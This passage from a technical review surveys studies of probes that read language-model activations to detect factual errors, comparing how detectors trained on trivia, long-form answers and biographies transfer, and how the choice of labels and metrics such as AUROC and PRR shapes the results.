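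Fujikawa and Sato trained separate detectors for short and long answers, so this drop is not a failure of transfer. But they had only 1,000 long answers for training, compared with nearly 4,000 trivia answers. The 10% cutoff also makes the long task harder, because it puts answers with 9% and 11% of their entities unsupported in different classes.

At a threshold that flags 10% of supported entities, the LoRA probe for the 8B model catches 91% of errors on trivia but 68% on LongFact. If the LongFact rates held for a text in which one detail in 30 is false, about four in five of the details the probe flagged would be correct.

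### Could the labels explain the gap?

Obeso and colleagues checked their annotation method by planting errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages. The method detected 729 of 904 planted errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities they had left unchanged. They also had a person label 50 entities from real outputs, and these labels matched Claude's on 84% of them.

The missed errors probably do little harm to the comparison. Whenever Claude marked a phrase that contained a planted error, it gave the right label. It apparently missed the other 175 by not marking them at all, and an unmarked entity never enters the test set. False alarms matter more, because they put correct entities among the errors. Suppose that a fraction a of the entities labeled false are actually correct, and that these mistakes are random. Then

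measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − a)(true AUROC − ½)

Random false alarms pull both probes' scores toward 0.5 by the same factor. If a is 0.25, for example, a true gap of 0.13 between the probes would appear as 0.10. This noise shrinks the measured gap, so it cannot be the cause of the gap.

Systematic false alarms in Claude's labels could favor the probe trained on long answers. The researchers instructed Claude to be skeptical of very specific or obscure claims, and they counted anything it could not verify as an error. Claude may therefore have wrongly marked true but obscure details as errors more often than other true details. A probe trained on Claude's labels could learn to flag such details, which would raise its score on a test that also used Claude's labels. The trivia-trained probe could not learn this because its labels came from a comparison with reference answers.

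The size of the scores suggests some effect like this. By the formula, a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of 1 − a/2. If 30% of the marked entities were really false and Claude wrongly flagged 15.8% of the rest, a would be about 0.27 and a perfect detector would score about 0.87. The LoRA probe scored 0.89. Either Claude made fewer false alarms on these answers than on the Wikipedia passages, or more than 30% of the entities were false, or the probe had learned some of Claude's labeling habits.

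But the probe cannot have learned mostly those habits, because probes trained on long answers also did well on TriviaQA, where the labels did not depend on Claude's web searches. On 224 answers, the 8B model's probe also had a slightly higher AUROC against labels from a different model, Claude Opus 4, than against the original labels (0.92 compared with 0.91). This is weaker evidence, because the two annotators are closely related and may have similar habits. Any bias in the original labels could spread to other detectors, since Fujikawa and Sato reuse them and *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes for Qwen2.5-7B on them.

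### Equal numbers of examples, unequal numbers of labels

Obeso and colleagues compared probes trained on equal numbers of examples. A trivia example has one labeled entity, the answer. Fujikawa and Sato report that the median Llama 3.1 8B answer in the released LongFact++ data has 13. A thousand examples would therefore provide about 13,000 labeled entities for the probe trained on long answers and 1,000 for the probe trained on trivia.

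The difference in the number of labels could account for some of the gap. The trivia-trained probes were still improving on long answers as their training set grew, so thirteen times as much trivia might have brought them closer. But label count is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the long-trained probes came second on the trivia test despite having about thirteen times as many training labels. The kind of text evidently matters too. Entities in the same answer share a topic, and errors cluster, so thirteen of them probably give a probe less information than thirteen unrelated questions would. A fairer comparison would keep one randomly chosen entity from each long answer.

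The filter on trivia questions may have affected training too. The probe's trivia training data included only facts that the model always got right or always got wrong, whereas a long answer will also include many that it might state correctly in one attempt and incorrectly in the next. Training on unfiltered trivia would show how much this difference matters and would require few resources.

### Detecting errors in other models' text

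Probes like this one detect errors about as well in other models' text as in their own model's, so the signal may not depend mainly on a model's awareness of its own ignorance. Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes for five models from four families, then had each model read answers written by the others and used its probe to score them. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result for the model's own text.

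When Mistral Small reads an answer by Llama, its activations cannot contain Llama's internal signals of uncertainty. The probe must be using something available to a model that only reads the text. It might be using Mistral Small's own knowledge of the subject, general signs of unreliability, such as an exact page number in the citation of an obscure paper, or both.

Two patterns in the results suggest that a probe's performance depends partly on what the reader model has learned. Probes on larger models did better on every model's text, and all the probes did better on text from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model's text may include correct facts that a small reader has not learned, which the small reader's probe then wrongly flags as errors. However, the LoRA probes for larger models have more trainable weights, which could explain some of their advantage.

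These results do not rule out that the probes read a model's own knowledge. Language models learn from similar data, so a fact missing from one model is often missing from another, and such a probe would still work on most of another model's text. A stricter test would use only facts that just one of two models knows, as in Kadavath and colleagues' trivia experiment, where the margin was only about six points. Obeso and colleagues pooled all the entities, so such facts may have had little influence on their figures.

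The cross-model results may also help explain the asymmetry. The failure to transfer from trivia to long answers fits better with probes that learn partly from how errors typically look in their training text than with probes that detect only a signal of the model's knowledge. Such a signal might be expected to look the same in a trivia answer and a paragraph, in which case training on trivia would transfer well. This evidence is only suggestive, because the cross-model tests used LoRA probes and the short-to-long tests used linear ones.

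Developers can reuse labeled long answers across models. A probe for Mistral Small did about as well when trained on Llama 3.1 8B's answers as when trained on Mistral Small's own, with a difference of at most 0.02. If one set of labels can serve several models, the cost of labeling long answers is a weaker reason to train on trivia instead.

### From LongFact answers to biographies

Training on long answers does not guarantee good transfer to other long answers. Qin and colleagues trained detectors on claims from Llama 3 8B's LongFact answers and tested them on claims from biographies the same model wrote. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct claims accepted and the share of false claims rejected, for which guessing gives 50%.

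| Method | Training data | Balanced accuracy on biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model "true or false" | none | 72.3% |
| Probe | LongFact | 71.1% |
| Probe | biographies | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | LongFact | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuned model | biographies | 78.2% |

The probe lost about six points when moved from LongFact to biographies and fell slightly below the untrained method. When the whole detector was fine-tuned, it lost less and kept a small advantage. Both sets of claims come from long answers by the same model, and only the prompts and subjects differ. Some of the loss that Obeso and colleagues found between trivia and long answers may therefore come from the change of subject, as with KEEN, rather than the change of length.

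Short questions can be useful alongside long-form training. Qin and colleagues turned each LongFact claim into a question with a correct answer, then trained the detector both to judge the claims and to answer the questions. They also added written explanations of the judgments, and together these changes raised balanced accuracy on LongFact from 76.1% to 79.6%. Obeso and colleagues also got their best overall results with a mix of long and short examples.

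Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, reported less favorable results for long-form training. They trained most of their detectors on claims from short PopQA answers and tested them on nine datasets, two of which contain claims from long answers. They also tested UHead, which other researchers had already trained on long text. UHead was the best detector on both long-answer datasets, which agrees with Obeso and colleagues, but it did poorly on the other seven. For Llama 3.1 8B, its average AUROC over the nine datasets was 0.63, compared with 0.71 for the claim's probability, which requires no training, and 0.78 for the best PopQA-trained detector.

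This does not necessarily contradict the finding that probes trained on long answers work on trivia. UHead relies on attention patterns and normally has access to the prompt and the full answer, but the test presented each claim alone, and the missing context may have hurt its performance. The PopQA-trained detectors also had an advantage because one of the nine datasets came from the same source as their training data. Still, the good transfer from long answers to trivia in Obeso and colleagues' study may depend on their type of probe or their varied prompts, and other detectors trained on long answers may not transfer as well.

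The highest published scores for long answers can be misleading because some of them measure agreement with something other than the facts. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe on about 293,000 phrases from long answers and reports AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.94. Part of the training rewards the probe for ranking phrases correctly within the same response, as within-response discrimination requires. But each phrase's label is the share of the model's other resampled answers that fail to support it, so a false date that the model repeats every time counts as certain. The probe therefore predicts which details the model would change on another attempt, and it could miss errors that the model makes consistently.

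## Probes moved between datasets of short and longer answers

When Obeso and colleagues moved a probe from trivia to long answers, the text length, subject matter and source of the labels all changed at once. Three studies from 2026 help separate the effects of these changes. They suggest that length may not be the main problem, because probes also lose accuracy when only the questions or the task change. One study also took probes trained on short answers and tested them on individual claims in biographies. The best of these probes beat chance but did little better than an uncertainty measure that needs no training.

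### Five degrees of mismatch

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, built a set of tests called ProbeDrift and used it to train and compare over 2,000 probes. These probes read a finished answer and give the whole answer one score. Each had 1,800 training examples, from one of five sources:

- the same dataset as the test ("in distribution")
- nine other datasets that mix question answering and summarization ("leave-one-out")
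- one other dataset with the same task as the test
- several datasets with a different task
- one dataset with a different task

Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. Suppose we discard a model's answers one at a time, starting with those that the probe scores as least reliable, and track the average correctness of the answers that remain. With a good probe, this average rises quickly. PRR compares the area under the resulting curve with the areas for a random order and for an oracle that always discards the worst remaining answer:

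PRR = (area for the probe − area for random order) ÷ (area for the oracle − area for random order)

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 is chance, and a negative PRR is worse than chance. Suppose one of four answers is wrong. The oracle discards the wrong answer first, so average correctness rises from 0.75 to 1 and stays there. A probe that discards it second has averages of 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1. If we use the mean of the four values as the area, the oracle scores 0.94, the probe 0.85 and a random order 0.75, so the probe's PRR is 0.56. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when answers are partly correct.

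The correctness values came mainly from AlignScore, a small language model that estimates how well an answer agrees with a reference. Stacey and colleagues also had an LLM judge, GPT-5, score answers from 0 to 1. The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with one of the more robust probes, a small neural network that reads activations from the model's middle layer, averaged over the answer's tokens. All training labels came from AlignScore.

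| Training data | Short answers, AlignScore | Short answers, LLM judge | Longer answers, AlignScore | Longer answers, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

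With AlignScore as the quality measure, the probe retains about three quarters of its PRR on short answers in the leave-one-out test, and roughly half when the mismatch is greater. On longer answers, its PRR falls almost to chance once the training data exclude the test dataset. No other trained method exceeded a PRR of 0.12 in that setting, and results for Gemma 2 9B were similar.

The probability the model assigned to its own answer, which needs no training to compute, had a PRR of 0.57 on short answers, higher than the probe's in every setting except in distribution. On longer answers, its PRR was at chance (−0.01), which fits the earlier finding that untrained signals weaken on long text.

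More training data did not solve the problem. On a smaller set of tests, four times as many examples raised the probe's average PRR from 0.36 to 0.40 in the leave-one-out setting, and from 0.30 to 0.32 after training on a different task. The probes seem to transfer poorly because the activation patterns that go with correct answers differ between datasets. Stacey and colleagues found the directions in the activations that best tracked AlignScore in the training data, then checked whether they also tracked it in the test data. For PubmedQA, one of the longer datasets, the rank correlation was 0.35 in distribution but −0.07 and −0.09 in the two mismatched settings they examined. Probes trained on PubmedQA itself still worked, so the activations contained information about correctness that probes trained on the other datasets did not learn to use.

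### Which tests go from short answers to longer ones

Most of the figures for longer answers do not measure transfer from short ones, because the training data usually consisted of other longer answers or of a mixture. The short-answer tests are SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA, whose answers average 1.5 to 2.5 words. The longer-answer tests are XSum (21 words on average) and CNN/DailyMail (54), which ask for summaries of news articles, and PubmedQA (37), which has biomedical questions.

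The appendix reports only two tests of probes trained mostly on short answers. In these, probes trained on six question-answering datasets were tested on XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Four of the six training datasets have short answers (SciQ, TriviaQA, CoQA and the multiple-choice exam MMLU), while TruthfulQA and the medical dataset MedQUAD usually require a sentence or more. The appendix also reports results for probes trained entirely on longer text, either MedQUAD or SamSum, a set of chat summaries.

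| Training data | XSum, AlignScore | XSum, LLM judge | CNN/DailyMail, AlignScore | CNN/DailyMail, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Six question datasets, mostly short answers | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| SamSum | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| MedQUAD | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

Training mostly on short answers worked about as well as training on chat summaries, and somewhat better than training on long medical answers. These differences are not reliable, because when Stacey and colleagues retrained a probe five times for one test on a different task, its PRR had a standard deviation of 0.10. A mixture of six datasets is also more varied than a single dataset. Still, the table shows no sign that training on short answers is a particular disadvantage.

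Most of the short-answer tests run in the opposite direction, from longer answers to short ones. In the three most mismatched settings, the probes were trained on MedQUAD answers or summaries, so the fall from 0.63 to between 0.26 and 0.35 is a loss in that direction. Obeso and colleagues found little loss when moving probes the same way, but their long answers and their trivia both relied on the model's memory for facts.

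The main reason for caution in applying ProbeDrift to biographies is that its summarization prompts include the article, so the model can make mistakes by misreading the article or adding to it, even if it has no gaps in its knowledge. AlignScore also compares the summary with a reference summary, so an accurate summary that picks out different details may get a low score. Even the longest answers average only 54 words. The results are good evidence that probes are fragile, but weaker evidence about long answers written from memory.

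Stacey and colleagues also tested probes that Obeso and colleagues had already trained on LongFact, LongFact++ and TriviaQA. Their average PRR on the longer answers was −0.02, which is chance level. The same probes also did badly on TriviaQA, even though it was part of their training data, with a PRR of 0.37 compared with 0.74 for a probe that Stacey and colleagues trained on TriviaQA themselves. Their poor result on the longer answers therefore doesn't show that training on long answers fails to help with other long answers.

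This type of probe had done very well on Obeso and colleagues' own trivia test, which was somewhat easier, so the new test's design probably explains part of the poor result. The new test treated each complete answer as a single entity, whereas the probes had learned to score separate names, dates and citations.

### How the choice of labels changes the result

On XSum, the probe trained mostly on short answers keeps 38% of its in-distribution PRR when AlignScore grades the summaries, and 76% when the LLM judge does. The probe and the summaries are the same in both cases. XSum is one of only two tests that go from short to longer answers, and its result can look like a clear failure or a partial success depending on the grader.

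The choice matters even more when the judge also supplies the training labels. Stacey and colleagues made this comparison on PubmedQA, one of the datasets with longer answers.

| Labels for training | Labels for testing | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | LLM judge | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
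| LLM judge | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| LLM judge | LLM judge | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

When the judge graded both the training and test answers, the probe scored 0.69 in distribution and kept two thirds of that (0.46) after training only on summaries. Measured by AlignScore, the same probe was at or near chance in every column, even when the training and test answers came from the same dataset. The two graders evidently measure different things. The 0.46 is encouraging, but it shows transfer from summaries to biomedical answers, which are both longer text. The table has no matching result for a probe trained only on short answers.

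In a small human check, the judge agreed with human preferences on longer text more than AlignScore did. One of the researchers compared pairs of outputs without seeing the automatic scores, and kept 50 pairs per dataset in which one output was clearly better. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judge scored 0.52 on XSum and AlignScore scored 0.32, though the confidence intervals overlap because there were so few pairs. The judge scored 0.80 on SciQ and 0.94 on TriviaQA, while AlignScore scored 0.84 on both.

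Answer length alone probably does not explain AlignScore's problems. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) reports that AlignScore and an LLM judge both separated correct answers from incorrect ones without a bias toward any length. On PubmedQA, however, the model sometimes answered with just yes or no, and AlignScore gave those answers low scores. A probe trained on such labels may partly learn to recognize a style of answer, which would help little on another dataset.

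### Changing the questions but not the length

A test in which answer length stays roughly constant helps show how much of the loss comes from length. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on HaluEval and PopQA, two other sets of short factual questions, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Their ordinary "binary" probe reads the last token of an answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. They compared it with a "four-class" probe designed to transfer better. The table gives AUROC.

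| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | binary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | four-class | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | binary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | four-class | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | binary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | four-class | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

For Gemma, the binary probe's performance drops by 0.12 on HaluEval and 0.23 on PopQA. In Obeso and colleagues' study, training on trivia instead of long answers lowered performance on long answers by about 0.10. So a change of questions can reduce performance as much as a change from trivia to long text. The comparison is rough because Bhandari and colleagues did not train probes on HaluEval or PopQA, and errors on those questions might be harder for any probe to detect.

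Faulty labels are another possible cause. PopQA's questions are about obscure people and things, many with ambiguous names, and the models sometimes responded with a request to clarify which one was meant. The automatic grader counted these requests as wrong answers. They made up 22% of Llama's responses to PopQA, 16% of Qwen's and 4% of Gemma's, but at most 1.4% of any model's responses to TriviaQA. Faulty labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemma's responses included the fewest of these requests and Gemma had the largest loss.

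Bhandari and colleagues designed the four-class probe to try to remove shortcuts. If a model's correct trivia answers tend to be shorter than its wrong ones, a binary probe can do well by detecting length, but it will fail on questions where that pattern doesn't hold. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe couldn't make this prediction from the answer or the added word alone. It did better than the binary probe in five of the six transfer tests.

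The scheme does not rule out shortcuts completely, because a probe could still learn that "True" usually fits short answers and "False" usually fits long ones. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might combine features in this way. The four-class probe also reads a different token from the binary one, which may explain some of its advantage.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma 3 12B. Both an ordinary linear probe and a more elaborate design did poorly overall when trained on two question-answering datasets and tested on a third. The paper suggests that the datasets differ too much in answer format and types of error.

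### From short questions to claims in biographies

ProbeDrift scores whole answers, and Bhandari and colleagues used only short ones. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer from short questions to atomic claims, the step that matters most for finding errors in biographies. Their "pretrained" probes were trained on about 7,000 short answers from seven datasets. Three contain questions with brief factual answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), two contain yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and two contain multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA and ARC). The researchers then applied the probes to claims from long texts without further training.

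Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B generated the texts, which were up to 512 tokens long. They included biographies of 100 people from the FActScore data, biographies of 50 other people, and texts about 50 subjects in each of seven other areas: artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films. One language model split the texts into claims, and another, GPT-5.4 mini, labeled each claim as correct or not.

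The result depends heavily on the probe's inputs. One version uses the model's thousands of final-layer activations at the last token. Another, called internal variance, uses only three numbers: two measures of how much the activations vary between layers, and token entropy. The next table gives the AUROCs of both, with entropy alone for comparison. Each cell lists the values for Qwen, Gemma and Llama, in that order.

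| What the score uses | Training data | FActScore biographies | Average of the eight other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer activations | short answers | 0.55 / 0.56 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.59 / 0.55 |
| Final-layer activations | 256 biography claims | 0.78 / 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.62 / 0.59 / 0.56 |
| Internal variance | short answers | 0.67 / 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.59 / 0.66 |
| Internal variance | 256 biography claims | 0.71 / 0.69 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.58 / 0.66 |
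| Token entropy | none | 0.67 / 0.69 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.61 / 0.66 |

The probe on final-layer activations transfers badly. It was one of the best on short questions, with an average AUROC of 0.82 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, but it barely beats chance on biography claims. Most of this drop occurs even when all the answers are short. For Qwen, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of only 0.60 when the researchers trained it on one question format, such as multiple choice, and tested it on another.

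Internal variance transfers much better. For Gemma and Llama, a probe trained on short answers did slightly better on the FActScore biographies than one trained on biography claims. The probe has only three inputs, so it can learn little that is specific to one dataset. But one of those inputs is entropy, which does nearly as well alone. Training on short answers improves on entropy by at most 0.02 on the FActScore biographies, and by nothing on average in the other sets. The probe may transfer well mainly because it uses entropy, which needs no training.

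Srey and colleagues describe the pretrained probes as a practical starting point for developers who have no labeled long answers. That seems fair, since these probes need only one generated text, while some other methods need five. But a developer could get much the same ranking from entropy. Performance also varied widely by subject. For Qwen, the internal-variance probe trained on short answers had an AUROC of 0.78 on films and 0.59 on events.

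On the FActScore biographies, probes trained on a few labeled biography claims did much better than probes trained on thousands of short answers, but on the second set of biographies they did only slightly better. For Qwen, a final-layer probe trained on just 64 claims had an AUROC of 0.65 on the FActScore biographies, compared with 0.55 for one trained on 7,000 short answers. Probes trained on 256 claims were ahead of the short-trained ones by 0.11 to 0.23 on the FActScore biographies, but by only 0.03 to 0.04 on the second set.

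Both sets contain biographies that the same models wrote in response to nearly identical prompts, so neither length nor genre can explain the difference. But the sets cover different people, and GPT-5.4 mini had reference evidence when it labeled the FActScore claims but not when it labeled the other sets. Probes trained on the first set may have learned something specific to its people or its labeling.

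The signal that transfers doesn't seem to depend on access to the model that wrote the text. When the smaller Qwen3 4B processed texts written by Qwen3 8B, its internal-variance probe, trained on short answers, had an average AUROC of 0.69 on the eight other datasets, compared with 0.68 for Qwen3 8B's probe. Obeso and colleagues' probes also worked on other models' text.

These AUROCs pool claims from many texts, so they do not show whether the probes can distinguish true from false claims within a single response. Unlike KEEN, the probes trained on short answers received a separate input for each claim, so they could in principle identify the false claims in a biography.

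## Estimating the risk of error before the first word

Most of the probes in the last two sections work on text that the model has already written. Pre-generation scores such as P(IK) and KEEN's are available earlier, in time to change how the model responds. Later studies confirm that a model's activations at the end of a prompt help predict whether the response as a whole will be right, though part of this success comes from recognizing the kind of question. KEEN's test is the only one covered here that checks whether prediction carries over from single-fact questions to texts with many claims.

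### Risk estimates for 15 kinds of task

In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B queries from over 700 datasets covering 15 kinds of task, including question answering, translation, summarization and dialogue. They used a small neural network to predict, from the activations at the last token of each query, whether the response would contain a hallucination. Its accuracy averaged 84.32%, with 74% for dialogue, 83% for question answering and 96% for number conversion.

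The labels came from three automatic measures. ROUGE-L counts the words that a response shares with a reference answer, QuestEval compares the two texts using questions, and an entailment model classifies whether one text follows from the other. A response was labeled faithful if it passed the entailment test and scored above the median on both other measures, and hallucinated if it failed the test and scored below both medians. Mixed cases got no label, which probably removed many of the hardest ones, and no person checked the remaining labels.

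These labels partly measure how open-ended a task is. Title generation had the highest hallucination rate, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the lack of a single right title, and number conversion had the lowest. When rates differ this much, a predictor can do well just by recognizing the task. If 90% of responses were hallucinated in one task and 20% in another, always guessing the more common label for each task would give an average accuracy of 85%. The study does not include this baseline.

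Recognizing the task can't fully explain the network's accuracy. In translation, the network was right 76.9% of the time, even though the two labels seem to have been about equally common. A baseline that used the query's perplexity was right 50.4% of the time, and its scores suggest that it gave nearly every query the same label. But the translation queries come from 394 datasets, with language pairs from French–English to Oriya–Urdu, so the network may have learned which languages Llama 2 handles badly. The question-answering datasets are just as varied and include yes-or-no questions and mathematics.

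The transfer tests fit this explanation. A network trained on question answering was right 73% of the time on question datasets it had not seen, and 65% on translation. One trained on translation was right only 37.5% of the time on questions, which is worse than a coin toss. The researchers also replaced Llama 2's activations with those of Mistral 7B on the same queries. Accuracy at predicting Llama 2's errors fell by less than four points on each of the four tasks tested, so most of the useful information is not specific to Llama 2's knowledge.

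The responses were probably short. The researchers capped them at 50 tokens when they measured generation time, and one of their example answers breaks off mid-sentence. Each response got one label, regardless of how many claims it made.

### How much the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a predictor can do using only the question. They used a text encoder to convert each question into a list of numbers, then trained a classifier on those numbers to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The encoder has only 22.7 million parameters, too few to store many facts, and it has no access to Llama. They compared the classifier with a probe on Llama's own activations.

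A classifier can use the question alone to predict whether an answer will be marked correct. A yes-or-no question is easier to get right by luck than an open one, and a model may be better at science than at history. Faulty reference answers also make some results predictable. One dataset asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", although he was also a mathematician. A classifier can learn that answers to questions about people's fields are usually marked wrong.

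The study also includes the closest thing to a test of whether errors in explanations can be predicted before generation. The Explain dataset extends the FActScore prompts with requests such as "Please give me an explanation about Breaking Dawn". Each response gets a single verdict, and about 32% of Llama 3 8B's responses count as correct. The next table gives AUROCs for Explain and ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. In the "new subjects" columns, the training and test data cover different subject areas.

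| Score | ParaRel | ParaRel, new subjects | Explain | Explain, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder (question only) | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Probe on Llama's activations | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Llama's confidence in its first token | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| The same, when told to answer in one word | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The probe scores 0.85 on explanations, but this falls to 0.69 on new subjects, only 0.07 above an encoder that has no information about Llama. On short questions about new subjects, the probe leads the encoder by 0.13. Seo and colleagues conclude that predictors based on activations generalize poorly to long answers. However, they trained the Explain probe on other Explain prompts, so the result does not show how well a probe trained on short questions would predict errors in explanations.

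The third row shows why the start of a long answer is a poor place to measure uncertainty. For 84.5% of the 2,152 test prompts, Llama's most likely first token was part of the subject's name. A model can repeat "Breaking Dawn" with high confidence even if it has no information about the book. When Llama was told to answer in one word, its most likely first token for this prompt was the beginning of "Twilight", the series the book belongs to. Producing that word requires some information about the book, so the model's confidence becomes somewhat informative.

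*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly small contribution from activations. Its strongest baselines used features of the prompt, including the category of the question. Adding the model's hidden state raised accuracy at predicting correctness by 2.4 percentage points overall but lowered it by 2.5 on obscure questions. The hidden state added 7.4 points when predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. The paper attributes this difference to refusal being the model's own decision, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

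### Predicting how much the answers would vary

If correctness is hard to read from activations because it depends on the outside world, a probe might do better with a target that depends only on the model. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy. For each question they drew ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated

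H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all ten agree, H is 0, and if all ten differ, it is log 10, or about 2.3. The probe predicts only whether H is high or low.

For short answers to factual questions, probes that read the end of the answer had AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes that read the last token of the prompt did slightly worse. As with SPANUQ, these AUROCs measure how well the probes predict variation in meaning, not errors. Some of the highest values arise because BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, has many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these can vary little in meaning, so a probe can do well by recognizing this type of question.

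Kossen and colleagues also tested "long" answers from two models with 70 billion parameters, and found that they could still predict semantic entropy well from the last prompt token. But these answers averaged only about 100 characters, versus 15 for the short ones, because the prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence". They are full-sentence answers to the same kind of single-fact question.

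On datasets not used to train them, the entropy probes detected errors better than probes trained on correctness, with AUROC about 8 to 10 points higher for short answers and 2 to 6 points higher for sentences. However, the main comparisons used activations from the end of the answer, so they do not show that the advantage exists before the model starts writing.

The target also stops working for biographies. Two answers belong to the same group only if each follows from the other, which will almost never be true of two texts with thirty claims each. All ten biographies of a person would be in separate groups, so every person would get the maximum entropy of 2.3 and the probe would have no differences to predict. Comparing individual claims avoids this problem, but the model has to write the claims first.

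### Scores before and after the same response

Predictions should improve if they are made after the response is written, and *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, September 2026) gives an idea of how much. The team trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning and used the same attempts to train CoCal, a small separate network that predicts whether a response is correct. One version of CoCal reads the finished response, while another reads only the last token of the prompt and is trained to predict the share of eight attempts that were right, a target much like the one for P(IK).

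The researchers tested both versions on the same responses to five sets of mathematics problems and five sets of factual questions, measuring AUROC and expected calibration error. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the mean forecast and the share of correct responses in each of ten forecast bands, with more weight given to bands with more forecasts.

| When the network makes its forecast | Mathematics, AUROC | Mathematics, calibration error | Factual questions, AUROC | Factual questions, calibration error |
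|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the response | 0.785 | 0.124 | 0.650 | 0.268 |
| After the response | 0.884 | 0.103 | 0.725 | 0.104 |

Ni and colleagues calculated each figure within a dataset and then averaged across datasets. The early score's results therefore don't benefit from the difference in difficulty between olympiad-style and textbook problems, although they can still benefit from differences in difficulty within a dataset.

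CoCal was trained only on mathematics, so the factual results test whether it transfers to factual questions. The early score still ranked these questions better than chance, but its probabilities were off by about 27 percentage points on average. Qwen answered about 31% of the factual questions correctly. Forecasting 31% for every question would have had a calibration error of about 12 points, though it could not have ranked the questions.

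For mathematics, the early score took 25 to 44 milliseconds, while the later one took 58 to 230 seconds because the model had to write a solution first. The early score was therefore 1,500 to 5,300 times faster. The researchers timed eight problems from each dataset, one at a time. They did not time the factual questions, where answers are usually shorter and the speedup is probably smaller.

The gap between the two scores only partly reflects the value of seeing the response. Ni and colleagues point out that they trained the two networks on different targets and had to approximate some of the prompt activations using saved copies of the model. Another part of the gap is unavoidable, because the early score is the same for every attempt at a question. The formula given earlier for pooled AUROC also applies here, with questions in place of responses and attempts in place of claims. If success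 rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect prompt-only score has an AUROC of only 0.83.

Prompt-only scores can work even when outputs are long. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used the last prompt token to predict whether a program would pass its tests. On 444 programming tasks, the AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. Although a program can be much longer than a biography, it gets a single pass-or-fail verdict, and a probe can do well by judging how hard the task is. A stronger baseline than prompt length, such as the text encoder that Seo and colleagues used, would show how much of the 0.881 comes from the task description alone.

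### Forecasting the quality of a whole text

In *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025) predicted graded scores instead of verdicts. Their method, now called PIE (performance interval estimation), predicts each score along with a range that should contain the true score 95% of the time. It uses the finished output as well as the prompt, so it is not a pre-generation method. They contrast it with "anticipatory" prediction, which they describe as harder.

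For one of the 11 datasets, Llama 3.2 11B wrote biographies of up to 769 tokens, and an automatic grader scored them with FActScore. Predictors trained on graded biographies had a typical error of 21 to 33 percentage points. The best one used the overlap in wording between three biographies of the same person. Averaged over all the datasets, the predicted score ranges were too narrow. Ranges based on the best measure of agreement between outputs contained the true score about 79% of the time, compared with less than 20% for those based on the model's stated confidence.

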